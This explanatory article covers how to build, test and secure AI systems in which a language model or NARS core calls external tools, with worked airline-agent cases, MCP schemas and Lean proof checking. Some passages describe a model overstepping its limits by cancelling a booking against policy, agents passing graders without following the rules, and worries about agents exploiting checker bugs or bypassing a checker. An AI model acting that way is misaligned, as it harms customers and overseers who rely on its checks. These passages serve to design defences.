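# Reasoning cores with external tools: how to build them, check them and keep them safe

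## What a reasoning core with external tools is

A reasoning core with external tools is a computer system in which a general program, the reasoning core, interprets a task, decides what to do next, and calls separate tools to do specific jobs. The tools are programs, services, devices or specialist models that can, for example, search the web, run code, query a database or check a proof. Such systems include chatbots that look up the news, coding assistants that run their own tests, and customer-service agents that change orders. In most of them the core is a language model, but in a few, mostly research systems, it is a logic program.

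### The parts and the cycle

The core does not run tools itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, states that "the model never runs anything on its own." The model produces only text, and to use a tool it writes a request in a fixed format that names the tool and supplies its arguments. The host, which is ordinary software, executes the request and passes back the result. It might query a database or make a payment, for example.

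A run begins when the host sends the core a task and a list of the available tools. The list gives each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema, which specifies the tool's arguments and their types in machine-readable form. The core replies with either an answer or a tool call. If it replies with a call, the host runs the tool, adds the tool return (whatever the tool sends back) to everything that came before, and sends it all to the core again. This repeats until the core answers. OpenAI's guide *Function calling* uses the example of a question about the weather in Paris. The model returns a call to a weather tool with Paris as the location, the developer's code fetches a reading of 25 degrees, and a second request sends the reading to the model, which writes the answer the user sees.

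The cycle can also stop without an answer. In Anthropic's version, the loop ends whenever the model stops for any reason other than a tool call, including a length limit or a refusal, so the host has to check why it stopped. A bigger problem in practice is that the core receives a tool's schema and results but never its code, so it can't directly inspect how the tool produced a result.

Hosts often do more than relay messages. In the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, the host also controls which connections the system may open, handles the user's consent and enforces security policy. It keeps the full conversation and sends each tool server only the context that server needs.

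A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and to write tool calls in the right format. Its knowledge is stored in billions of numerical weights, which nobody can read as a list of statements. It usually picks its words with some randomness, so the same request can lead to different tool calls.

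A symbolic inference engine is a program that stores statements in a formal language and derives new ones by explicit rules, so that a person can inspect each step. One unusual example is NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, which the computer scientist Pei Wang has developed since the 1980s. A classical theorem prover starts from fixed axioms, whereas Wang (2025), in *A Logical Model of Intelligence*, treats everything in NARS as a belief that new evidence can revise. The core and host are separate in NARS too. According to *NARS as an AGI*, a set of notes on the system, the host system or a peripheral device normally executes operations, rather than the inference engine.

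Both kinds of core need a language interface, the part that translates between natural language and the formal language of a core or tool. With a symbolic core, the interface has to translate everything the user writes. *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) describes a pipeline that turns a problem written in ordinary language into a formal representation and compiles that into Narsese, the language of NARS. The reasoning engine then makes the final decision. When the core is a language model, most of the translation happens between the core and its tools, for example when "last night around eight" has to become a timestamp that a tool accepts.

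### Where the design comes from

Wang argued for this arrangement long before language models made it common. Wang (2006), in *Artificial Intelligence*, objected to the obvious way of building a general system, which was to bundle AI's many specialized techniques. Because the techniques rest on different assumptions, passing data among them is easy but doing it consistently is not. Wang proposed instead a single "intelligent core" that represents every other technique as a tool, together with its preconditions and expected effects. The core picks a tool, invokes it, monitors the process and checks the result. If no tool fits, it works out a good-enough answer by itself. Wang compares the core to a pair of hands. For any given job, somebody can build a machine that does better than bare hands, but a collection of such machines does not replace the hands. The proposal goes back to a symposium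 paper of October 2004, which Wang, in *Selected Papers of Pei Wang*, sums up as the view that AI "should, and can, be treated as a whole".

Two terms in that proposal, precondition and effect, were already standard in AI planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions. A precondition must be true before a tool call for the call to work or be allowed. An effect is what the call changes or makes known. Wang warns in *From NARS to a Thinking Machine*, also from 2006, that the core usually never knows all the preconditions and effects of an operation, so it has to collect feedback after each operation and check whether it has reached its goal. This warning applies well beyond NARS.

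Karpas, Abend and colleagues (2022) describe a similar design in *MRKL Systems*, which does not cite Wang and was motivated by practical problems. They worked at AI21 Labs, which sold language models. The models of the time could not access current facts or a client's private data and were bad at arithmetic, and retraining a huge model for every new task cost too much. Their system uses a router, a fairly small neural network that sends each query to the most suitable expert module, such as a calculator, a currency converter, a database or a specialised language model. If no expert suits the query, it goes to the general language model.

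Their calculator experiment is still useful because it shows where the errors occur. They trained the system to extract the numbers and the operation from a question and pass them to a calculator. After training only on single-digit sums, it added numbers of up to nine digits without a mistake, whereas GPT-3, an OpenAI model of the time with no calculator, fell from 80% correct on three-digit sums to 9% on five-digit ones. But a version trained on numerals got only 16% right when the numbers were written out as words. The calculator had removed arithmetic mistakes, so all of these errors came from passing it the wrong numbers or the wrong operation.

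Current agents combine features of both designs. The language model now does the routing itself and receives each result before choosing the next call, which gives it a chance to do the monitoring and checking that Wang assigned to the core.

### An airline agent, run by run

Suppose a customer asks an airline agent to cancel a booking. The agent has four tools: one looks up a booking, one reports whether a flight has flown, one computes the hours since a given time, and one cancels a booking. The airline allows a cancellation only if no flight in the booking has flown and the booking is under 24 hours old.

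The case is a simplified version of one in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test in which language-model agents serve simulated customers. The airline agent has 13 tools and can read or change a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations only through them. The full cancellation policy has exceptions that the simplified version omits, such as for flights the airline cancelled. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents cope with emotional customers, still uses the 24-hour rule and the ban on cancelling a partly flown trip.

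Suppose the customer writes at 16:00 on 12 May. The outbound flight was due to leave at 13:00 that day but is still on the ground. A correct run looks like this.

| Call | Argument | Return | Change in the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up reservation | K7PQ2M | Booked 11 May, 20:00; flights on 12 and 19 May | None |
| Has it flown? | Outbound flight, 12 May | No, delayed | None |
| Has it flown? | Return flight, 19 May | No | None |
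| Hours since | 11 May, 20:00 | 20 | None |
| Cancel reservation | K7PQ2M | Done | Booking goes from active to cancelled |

The table is a short form of a trace, the record of a run's calls, their arguments and results, and the states before and after. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) includes the same idea in its formal model of an agent. In that model, the state of the world consists of the contents of the databases and a log of every action, observation and message. A tool call may change the databases, and every step, even a plain message to the customer, adds to the log.

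The log matters because an agent can leave the database in the correct final state without following the policy. τ-bench grades a run by comparing the final database with the one correct outcome and by looking for required information in the agent's replies. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may carry out a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, against the policy, and still pass. Similarly, if the airline agent cancels K7PQ2M immediately, it leaves exactly the same database as the careful run, and only the log shows that it skipped the checks.

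In a variation of this case, the outbound flight leaves at 13:00 as planned, with the customer on board. The core uses the wrong tool: it skips the flight-status tool and relies on the reservation look-up, which lists the booking as "confirmed". That result is correct but doesn't show whether the plane has left, and the core cancels a trip that is half flown. *ToolMATH* (2026), a benchmark for long chains of tool calls, has a label for this kind of error that covers both calling an irrelevant tool and leaving a suitable one unused.

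A wrong argument is harder to spot because the call looks fine. Say the flight is delayed again, but the customer booked on 10 May and changed a seat at 11:00 on 12 May. The look-up returns both times. The core passes the time of the seat change to the hours tool, gets 5, and treats a two-day-old booking as new. A format check would not catch the error, because the argument is a valid time. *FAMA* (2026), which sorts the failures of tool-using agents by cause, includes taking the wrong ID, price or date from a correct return.

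Sometimes the core lacks a value that a tool needs and makes one up. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* gives the example of a user who asks "What's the weather?" without naming a place; the model may fill in New York. Anthropic reports that its Opus models are much more likely than its Sonnet models to notice that a value is missing and ask for it. The survey *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) cites a study of unclear user instructions that found this problem more widely, with models tending to invent a plausible value when they should have asked the user.

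The core can also fail because a tool gives it false information, even if it does everything else right. For example, if the outbound flight has left but the departures database is four hours behind, the flight-status tool returns "not flown". To the core, this false return looks like any other. In a misreading, by contrast, the tool returns correct information, but the core miscounts it or attaches it to the wrong customer. A stronger model may misread less often, but it is no better at detecting a stale database unless it has a second source to consult or some reason to distrust the first.

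The last case involves no factual error. The core correctly sees that the booking is 30 hours old but cancels it anyway because the customer cites illness. This is forbidden, but the cancel tool accepts any reservation it receives. Yao and colleagues built some of their rules into the tools, so that, for example, using a payment method missing from the customer's profile produces an error. Other rules, such as baggage allowances, appear only in the policy text, so the agent has to apply them itself. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* shows one way to encourage this.

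That 2026 paper has the agent write out a checklist before it acts. In its worked example, the agent marks each rule as failed because the booking is five days old, the reason is personal and one flight date has already passed. The checklist helps, but the model that writes it may still disregard it.

To the airline, these four runs look much alike because each ends with the loss of a booking that should have been kept. They also overlap in the trace, so *ToolMATH* allows several labels for one failed run. But the remedies have little in common, and which of them an airline needs depends on what it wants to know about its agent.

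### Does it work, can anyone show it, and what can it harm?

A reliable system does its task consistently across repeated runs and changed conditions, and signals when it is likely to fail. One successful run is weak evidence of reliability. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have surpassed, completed about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of completing a task on all eight attempts was about 25%.

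Verification means showing, before the system acts, that it will keep to a stated rule, which no number of test runs can do. For the airline, this need not involve the core. A few lines of code in the host can check the age of the booking and the status of each flight against the two rules, and block the cancel call if either rule is not met. That stops the 30-hour cancellation every time, whatever the customer says. It also stops the seat-change mistake, provided the code reads the booking time from the database rather than accepting the core's figure of 5 hours. It does not fix the problem of the stale departures database, because the guarantee holds only if the check receives correct data.

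Safety concerns the harm the system can do, which depends on its tools at least as much as on the quality of its core. Without the cancel tool, the airline agent can misinform a customer or reveal someone's travel plans, but it cannot make anyone lose a seat. If the agent has a tool that issues refunds, the same mistakes cost money.

An airline can have any one of these properties without the others. It is trivial to prove that an agent that refuses every request will never break either rule, but no customer could use it to cancel a booking. An agent that handles 99 requests in 100 correctly may be good enough for seat changes but unacceptable for large refunds. A success rate from tests with honest customers is a poor guide to how often the agent will fail when somebody tries to trick it.

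## Dividing the work between the core and its tools

Moving a job out of the core changes where mistakes can happen. The calculator at AI21 Labs made no arithmetic errors, but it depended on a language model to pass it the right numbers. Designers face the same trade-off with every part of a task. They can divide the work in three main ways. A language model can run the task and call tools for particular jobs. A symbolic engine can run the task and use language models as some of its tools. Or a language model can propose answers while a separate program accepts or rejects them.

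Suppose a storm cancels a flight with 180 passengers. The airline has to find them seats on other flights, keep families together and leave at least an hour for every connection. Any of the three arrangements could be used for this job, but each would fail in a different way.

### A language model that calls tools

In most current systems, a language model controls the tools. Here the model searches the web for news of which airports have reopened, queries the airline's database for free seats, and writes a short program that matches passengers to seats. If the program splits a family of five across two flights, the model can detect this, add a rule and run the program again. The main attraction is that nobody has to plan this sequence in advance. The model can also act on a message such as "my father can't manage stairs", even if the database has no field for that information.

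The matching belongs in a program because language models are unreliable at long exact computations. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models to add two numbers and write only the answer, with 100 sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all became much less accurate as the numbers got longer. A version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code did far better, since it usually computed the sum with a few lines of Python. Its remaining errors came from not running code or from miscopying the result.

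In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) make the stronger claim that a tool lets a model produce solutions it otherwise could not. They start from an earlier theorem about reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and earns a reward for correct answers. Under the theorem, this training can make a text-only model's good solutions more frequent, but it cannot add a solution that started with zero probability.

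Lin and Xu's own theorem is about trajectories, the complete texts of a model's runs on a problem, including tool calls and returns. A solution that turns up once in a trillion runs is useless in practice, so they count only trajectories that the model produces with a probability of at least ε, a small threshold. This set is the model's empirical support. The theorem is that, for some ε and some family of problems, the empirical support of a text-only model is a strict subset of that of the same model with a deterministic tool.

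The proof has two halves. First, a model with a tool can ignore it, so it can write anything that the text-only model can. Second, there are problems on which it can do more. Lin and Xu construct one whose solution requires the value H(x), where H is a random oracle: an imaginary black box that assigns each new input a random string of m bits and always repeats the same string for the same input. No amount of reasoning reveals H(x). The model with the tool looks it up, whereas the text-only model has to guess, and succeeds with probability 2^−m. If p is the probability of the correct trajectory y* with the tool, and q its probability without, then

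q(y* | x) = p(y* | x) · 2^−m

If p is one half and m is only 20 bits, q is about one in two million. Any ε between q and p then separates the two models.

The first half may not hold, because a model that can ignore its tool will not always do so. Once the model puts some of its probability on tool calls, a text solution whose probability was just above ε may fall below it. The second half relies on p not being tiny, in other words on the model already calling the tool at the right moment and using the result properly.

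The random oracle is also an idealisation. Lin and Xu offer it as a stand-in for real hash functions, which turn any input into a short scrambled string, but a real hash function is a public procedure that a model can follow step by step. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, compute the hash function MD5 through 196 tool calls, each dependent on earlier ones. Of 105 runs, 34 produced an answer, and 21 of those answers were correct. Pai and Xian then replaced the exact arithmetic tools with a second copy of the model, which took a majority vote over three attempts at each step, and the two copies could still compute the hash.

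Only the argument about token use carries over from random oracles to real problems. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. A program that checks every number up to ten million takes a few dozen tokens, and it would take no more for ten billion. A model that checks the numbers in prose needs tokens in proportion to the limit. Lin and Xu conclude that for any token budget there is a problem size at which the program still fits and the prose version does not. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that models used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on even a single calculation.

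This argument compares two ways to carry out the same algorithm, so it does not rule out a shorter algorithm that needs no tool. For example, a text-only model can add up the numbers from 1 to ten million with the formula n(n+1)/2. The budget also includes everything that passes in and out of the tool. A program that solves 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknowns is short only if the million coefficients are already in a file. Long tool outputs also make every later step of the run use more compute, an effect that *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) measures.

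Lin and Xu also tested the idea on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, giving it 256 attempts at each of 512 hard competition problems. The model solved 15.4% of the problems only with a Python tool and 1.8% only without it. The gain was about nine percentage points even on problems that depend mostly on abstract insight. The model with the tool had also gone through extra reinforcement learning, while the paper labels the text-only baseline simply as Qwen3-8B, so training may explain part of the difference.

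A model may still use its tools badly. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) gave seven models competition problems for which code helps but is not enough. Access to code raised GPT-5's share of correct answers from 67.5% to 71.9%, but it also raised the share of the reference solution's steps missing from its reasoning, from 38.8% to 43.8%. In one example, a model ran numerical searches for a minimum that it should have derived. This should concern anyone who needs the argument, though it may not matter to an airline that needs only the number. Some tools also add very little. In *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026), a text-only model matched or beat tool-using agents on several tests of chart reading, text recognition and mathematics.

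### A symbolic engine that calls language models

With a symbolic core, the language model is one of the tools. Suppose NARS runs the storm job. A passenger's email goes to a language model, which returns the statement "passenger 12 is a wheelchair user" in Narsese. NARS already holds the belief that wheelchair users need a boarding lift. The two statements share the term "wheelchair user", so an inference rule can combine them into a new belief that passenger 12 needs a boarding lift. Anyone who doubts the conclusion can trace it back to the email. If the passenger later writes that the wheelchair was for somebody else, NARS can revise the belief.

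Wang designed NARS to work when knowledge and resources are always insufficient. The system has finite processing capacity, must respond in real time, and accepts new tasks at any moment on any subject that Narsese can express. Its beliefs are meant to summarise its experience, not to describe the world as it is, and each belief's degree of truth depends on the evidence for it.

*The Conceptual Design of OpenNARS 3.1.0* (Wang, Hammer and colleagues, 2020) describes how the open-source version works. Everything the system does is a response to a task, which may be new information to absorb, a goal to achieve, or a question about its beliefs or desires. Its memory consists of concepts, each named by a term such as "wheelchair user". A concept holds or links to the tasks and beliefs that the system can use directly in inferences about that term. This keeps the search small, because the rules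 normally need two premises with a term in common.

In each cycle the system selects a task and a belief, applies the rules that fit them, and feeds the results back as new tasks. Selection is random but weighted by priority, so low-priority items still come up occasionally. An item's priority fades over time towards a floor that depends on its long-term value. When a store is full, the item with the lowest priority is removed. A rebooking for a flight that leaves in 20 minutes would therefore get most of the processing, while next week's rebookings would advance slowly. Each inference takes on the order of a millisecond, and the system can give its best answer so far whenever somebody asks.

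The same design makes NARS a poor choice for the seat matching. NARS doesn't guarantee that it will meet a deadline or consider every relevant belief, and with 180 passengers and a fixed number of seats, one overlooked fact can leave somebody stranded at the airport. It is better to leave the matching to one of the outside tools that Wang's proposal allows. NARS+ is the NARS core together with those tools. In the 2020 design, the tools would connect to the core through channels. Each channel manages one type of interaction with the outside and can start processes there. A seat-matching program could sit behind one channel and a language model behind another. NARS should have information about each tool's preconditions and effects.

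A NARS core with many tools is so far mostly a design. Wang's overview of January 2025 lists practical applications among the topics still under consideration. It names the control mechanism and the input and output channels as the focus of current development, and a NARS with many tools would depend on those parts. The 2026 pipeline that compiles written problems into Narsese tests only the link between language and the engine. Language-model agents already handle the airline tasks in τ-bench, but no published demonstration shows NARS running tools on that scale. The case for a symbolic core is that people can inspect and correct its reasoning, but it is unknown whether such a core would complete the airline tasks.

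### A model that proposes and a checker that decides

The airline might not care how the core reasons if it could check the result. In the third arrangement, a language model writes a complete list of new seat assignments, and an ordinary program checks it. The program confirms that every passenger appears exactly once, that no flight has more passengers than seats, and that every connection allows an hour. If the list puts 31 people in 30 seats, the program rejects it and reports the problem to the model, which tries again.

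Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues presented the best-known form of this loop in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). They had found that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans for standard planning problems would work, and that asking the model to criticise its own answers did not help. In graph colouring, a related problem, self-criticism made the results worse because the model failed to recognise correct answers and replaced them.

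Their framework pairs the model with external critics. Hard critics test correctness, and all of them must approve a plan before the system returns it. Soft critics judge qualities such as style and may themselves be language models. A controller collects the objections and turns them into the next prompt. With up to 15 rounds of feedback from a plan validator, the success rate rose to 82% on Blocksworld, a set of block-stacking puzzles, and to 70% on a delivery problem. It reached only about 10% on a version of Blocksworld with misleading names.

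Even in that last case, any plan the system returned was correct by the validator's model of the problem. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore credit the critics with the system's soundness, meaning that it returns only correct plans. They say its ability to find a plan when one exists, called completeness, depends on which plans the model can generate.

Mathematics has since provided a much larger example. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Anthropic's Claude. It was written in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. The proof filled 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, far more than anyone could read, but establishing that it was correct took only a day.

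*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how the proof was checked. Experts had already examined the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Dozens of people compiled the proof. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly Mathlib's statement, and several proof checkers accepted every step. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that one independent checker processed the full proof in under half an hour. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) repeated the main checks on other computers and found no errors.

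Nobody had to trust Claude for any of this. *Riemann con leche* explains that Lean is built around a small component called the kernel, which every proof has to pass (Breitner, 2026). If Claude had written ten thousand false steps, the kernel would have rejected each of them, and Claude would only have wasted time. The result depends on the kernel and the statement, which are both tiny compared with the 17 million lines.

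The kernel can have bugs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) cites two reports on such bugs from August 2026 alone and notes that AI agents have become very effective at finding them. Some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug to get a false proof accepted, although Breitner had not seen one try without being told to. The remedy was to use several independent checkers. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, provided that standard set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both con-leche and the proof under Breitner's supervision, and Lean's official kernel then checked the proof.

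The statement is harder to protect, because no checker can tell whether it expresses what people meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That error would do little harm, since nobody could prove the statement. An error that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because the checker will accept a proof of the wrong statement.

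A formal statement can differ greatly from what the paper claims. In October 2026 OpenAI published 290 mathematical results with accompanying Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the Lean code had passed could easily assume so. For some theorems the statement alone takes thousands of lines of definitions, which people have to check by hand.

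The airline's checker has both of these weaknesses in a milder form. Its rules may leave out something passengers care about, such as an overnight wait, and it may contain a bug. It also relies on seat counts that can change while it runs, a problem mathematics avoids because a theorem stays true. Rejected proposals are harmless only as long as nobody acts on them, so the model must not issue any tickets before the checker approves the list.

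### What current models can do without a solver

Some language models can now plan without tools. Kambhampati and colleagues built their framework on the view that language models cannot plan, which was a fair reading of the evidence in 2024. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave models 360 new planning problems, some with solutions of several hundred steps, and allowed no tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best of three conventional planning programs, each with 30 minutes per problem, solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-3.5 solved none. When the researchers replaced every meaningful name in the problems with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231.

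The totals hide large differences between types of problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 problems about making sandwiches for children, while the program with the best total solved 23. On problems about planetary rovers, Gemini solved only 16 of 45 and the same program solved 31. Gemini also needed far more computing power than the planners, which run on a single processor core and typically finish within seconds. Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through a validator and threw out the invalid ones, so their experiment used a checker too.

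Models look weaker at exact bookkeeping, though the evidence is older and less consistent. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested twelve models on tasks such as tracking a shuffled sequence, and estimated that accuracy without tools falls below 50% somewhere between 19 and 31 steps. On the shuffling task, the models got 76–94% right with tools and 17–42% without. Guo and colleagues attribute the limit to the architecture of language models. The long plans in Corrêa's tests make such a fixed limit hard to believe, and the estimate is based partly on GPT-4o, which is now old. Small models remain poor at arithmetic. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) found that five of them got between 25% and 61% of short multiplications right.

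How much a solver helps now depends on the model using it. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), a pipeline built around a formal planning language brought GPT-5.4 to 100% on three of four tasks, well above its scores alone. Gemini 3 Flash scored about 97% with or without the pipeline. Large tool sets cause separate difficulties. On *PlanBench-XL* (2026), where an agent has to navigate a very large collection of tools, the best model reached 77% and most stayed below 60%.

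Newer models have since replaced the leading ones in these tests, so the figures probably understate what a model can do alone today. They weaken one reason for using a solver, that the model could not find the answer itself, but the other reasons remain. A model that solves 245 of 360 problems does not flag which of its other plans are wrong, so a validator is still needed to identify them. A conventional planner also often finds a plan with a fraction of the computation. An airline might now let the model propose the seats without a matching program, but it should keep the checker.

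### Deciding which subtasks belong in a tool

A designer can start by splitting the job into subtasks and writing down the input each one needs and what would count as a correct result. For most subtasks, answering five questions is then enough to decide whether the core or a tool should do the work.

1. Does the result have to be exact? If one wrong digit or one forgotten passenger spoils it, a program should compute it. Counting 180 people against the free seats on nine flights is a job for code, while judging whether a message sounds urgent is not. The host should also carry the result to wherever it is needed, so that the core has no chance to miscopy it.

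2. Does the answer change, or is it private? A model's weights hold nothing about tonight's free seats, however capable the model is. This subtask needs a search or a database query, even if the model could produce a plausible answer without one.

3. Can a program check the answer? If so, the core may propose it by any method, and the checker should run in the host, where the core cannot skip it. If only part of the goal is checkable, the designer should split it. Code can enforce the one-hour connection, but a person or a model has to judge whether an itinerary is reasonable for someone travelling with a baby.

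4. Is the tool worth its cost? The price of a call includes the tokens to describe the tool, write the request and read the return, as well as the new mistakes that it makes possible. The simplest test is to run the same tasks with and without the tool. In *ToolMATH*, the right tools made a large difference on hard problems with many steps, but models solved many of the ordinary problems without them.

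5. Does the subtask change anything outside the system? If so, it needs a tool in any case, and the question is how narrow that tool should be. Issuing a ticket should have its own tool, which accepts one passenger and one approved seat. If the core can also issue tickets from a general code-running tool that has write access to the booking database, it can bypass the checker.

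## Translating between natural language, formal language and tool calls

A customer writes, "Please cancel my trip, I only booked it last night around eight." The airline's cancel tool accepts a reservation code, and its hours tool accepts a date and time. The core has to turn the message into those values, and it can lose or add meaning when it does. "Last night" depends on when the customer wrote the message, and "eight" depends on the customer's time zone. Translation is harder for a symbolic core, because it can use facts and rules only as logical formulas.

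### Names, descriptions and schemas

Developers write a tool's schema in JSON Schema, a standard notation for the structure of data. The full definition of the hours tool, with its name and description, might be:

```json
{
  "name": "hours_since",
  "description": "Hours from a past time until now",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "time": { "type": "string", "description": "Local date and time" }
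    },
    "required": ["time"]
  }
}
```

The core's call to the tool then looks like this:

```json
{ "name": "hours_since", "arguments": { "time": "2026-05-11T20:00" } }
```

Software then checks the call against the schema. A call fails if it has no time, or has a number in place of the text. But this schema accepts any text, including "yesterday". A stricter schema could require a date format, but it couldn't ensure that the date is correct.

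Schemas also leave out conventions that a human colleague would explain. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a support-ticket tool whose schema doesn't specify how to write a due date, whether a user's ID is "USR-12345" or just "12345", or which optional fields belong with an urgent ticket. Anthropic addresses this by putting a few sample calls in the tool's definition. In its own tests, these examples raised accuracy on complicated arguments from 72% to 90%.

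When a call fails, the wording of the error can help the core correct the call. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) separates protocol errors, such as a call to an unknown tool, from execution errors, such as a date out of range or a broken business rule. Hosts should pass execution errors to the model, because it can often fix the arguments and try again. In the page's example, a tool rejects a departure date in the past and includes today's date in the error message.

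### What changed in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives hosts and tools a common format for these definitions, calls and results. A developer who connects a booking system through MCP can use it with any host that supports the protocol, instead of writing a new connection for each one. Anthropic launched MCP in November 2024. By July 2026, developers were downloading its main software libraries almost half a billion times a month, according to the protocol's official blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

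The 28 July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol lets input schemas contain alternatives and conditions, according to an earlier post on the release candidate (Model Context Protocol, 2026). For example, an airline could require either a reservation code or a surname with a flight number, and validation would reject a surname alone. A tool can also publish an output schema, which may now describe any JSON value, including a plain list or number. The server must return data that fits this schema, and the host should check that it does. The check catches a missing field but not an out-of-date flight status, which still has the right format.

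The revision also changed how tools keep track of earlier calls. Previously, a server could assign each connection a session number and store information under it that the model couldn't see. Now each request is independent, so a tool that needs to keep information between calls returns a handle, an identifier that the model passes back as an ordinary argument. For example, a tool that places a hold on seats could return a handle for that hold, which the ticketing tool would then require.

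The MCP team prefers this arrangement because the model can see the handle, reason about it and carry it from one tool to another. The arrangement also gives the model one more value to copy. If the handle is a long random string, a copying mistake will almost certainly produce an unknown handle and an error. But if the model swaps two customers' handles, both calls pass validation. The protocol's guidance is therefore for servers to check on every call that the caller is allowed to use the handle.

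A server can now also respond to a call by requesting more information. The host puts the question to the user and repeats the call with the answer attached. Tools can use this to get a missing value or a confirmation, but only if the developer foresaw the need. If the core has already invented a value to fill the gap, the call arrives complete, so the missing value doesn't trigger a request.

### Single calls or a program

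The core can make tool calls one at a time and read every result, or it can write a program that makes many calls and reports only the final result. In Anthropic's example, a model has to find which team members exceeded their travel budget. With single calls, it fetches the expenses of 20 people, reads up to 100 lines for each, and adds up the amounts itself. If it writes a program instead, a loop fetches and sums the expenses, and the model sees only the names of the two or three people who went over budget.

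On complex research tasks, this method cut average use from 43,588 tokens to 27,297, a saving of 37%. Accuracy rose slightly, from 25.6% to 28.5% on an internal search test and from 46.5% to 51.2% on another benchmark. A separate post by Anthropic reports a saving of 98.7%, from 150,000 tokens to 2,000, in an example where the agent reads only the tool definitions it needs instead of loading them all in advance. Tool search can achieve much of that saving without generated code, so the 37% figure is a better guide to how much the generated code saves.

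The same post shows why long returns are a problem. To copy the transcript of a two-hour meeting from one service to another with single calls, the model has to read the whole text and write it out again, which could add 50,000 tokens and introduce copying mistakes. A program avoids this by passing the text directly from one tool to the other.

But a program also repeats any misunderstanding. Suppose the airline's core writes a loop that checks the connections of 180 passengers, and it mistakes the scheduled arrival time for the actual one. All 180 checks will be wrong, and the core will receive only the final list. With single calls, it might have noticed that the first flight was three hours late. Anthropic advises developers to document what each tool returns, and to use single calls when the model should reason about intermediate results. Generated code also needs a sandbox, a closed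 environment that limits what the code can reach and use.

### From English to Narsese

*From Natural Language to Executable Narsese*, by Mina Gabriel and Pei Wang, sets out the steps of translation for a symbolic core. In one of its problems, Jasiah values creativity and loves drawings, and anyone who does both is artistic. The question is whether Jasiah is not innovative.

1. The English becomes first-order logic, a standard formal language for statements about individuals and their properties. The first fact becomes values_creativity(Jasiah). The rule becomes ∀x (loves_drawings(x) ∧ values_creativity(x) → artistic(x)), where ∀x means "for every x" and ∧ means "and".

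2. A compiler turns each formula into Narsese. It is an ordinary program that breaks the formula into parts and rewrites them by fixed patterns. The first fact becomes `<Jasiah --> values_creativity>.` and the question becomes `(-- <Jasiah --> innovative>)?`, where the two hyphens at the start mean "not".

3. OpenNARS for Applications (ONA), a version of NARS for practical use, loads the facts and rules, runs 20 inference cycles and then receives the question.

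4. A script converts ONA's graded answer into one of three labels: True, False or Uncertain.

In the example, nothing links drawings or creativity to innovation. ONA can derive neither the statement nor its opposite, so the label is Uncertain, which is correct.

The last step discards a good deal of information. A NARS belief has two numbers, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PCRLLM*, define in terms of evidence. If w⁺ is the amount of evidence for a statement and w is all the evidence for and against it, then

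frequency f = w⁺ / w

confidence c = w / (w + 1)

The script uses only the frequency, f. It returns True if f is at least 0.50, False if f is at most 0.05, and Uncertain otherwise. Evenly divided evidence therefore counts as True, while False requires at least 95% of the evidence to be negative. This may do no harm in puzzles where the evidence all points one way, but it would be a strange rule for deciding whether a passenger may fly. The script also ignores confidence, so it labels a statement True whether it has one piece of supporting evidence (confidence 0.5) or a thousand (confidence 0.999).

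A question is also labelled Uncertain when ONA returns nothing. The label therefore covers both questions that the facts don't settle and questions that ONA could have answered with more cycles. Gabriel and Wang acknowledge that using a different number of cycles or different thresholds might change how many answers are labelled Uncertain.

A NARS core can use both frequency and confidence to decide when to call a tool. *DriftScript* (Brady, 2026) describes an engine derived from ONA that combines them into an expectation, e = c(f − 0.5) + 0.5, where f is frequency and c is confidence. A frequency of 1 gives an expectation of 0.75 with one piece of evidence and almost 1 with a thousand. The engine executes an operation when its expectation exceeds a set threshold. The engine's server can then send the operation's name and arguments to a web address the developer has chosen, much as a host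 passes on a language model's tool calls.

### Where the compiler changes the meaning

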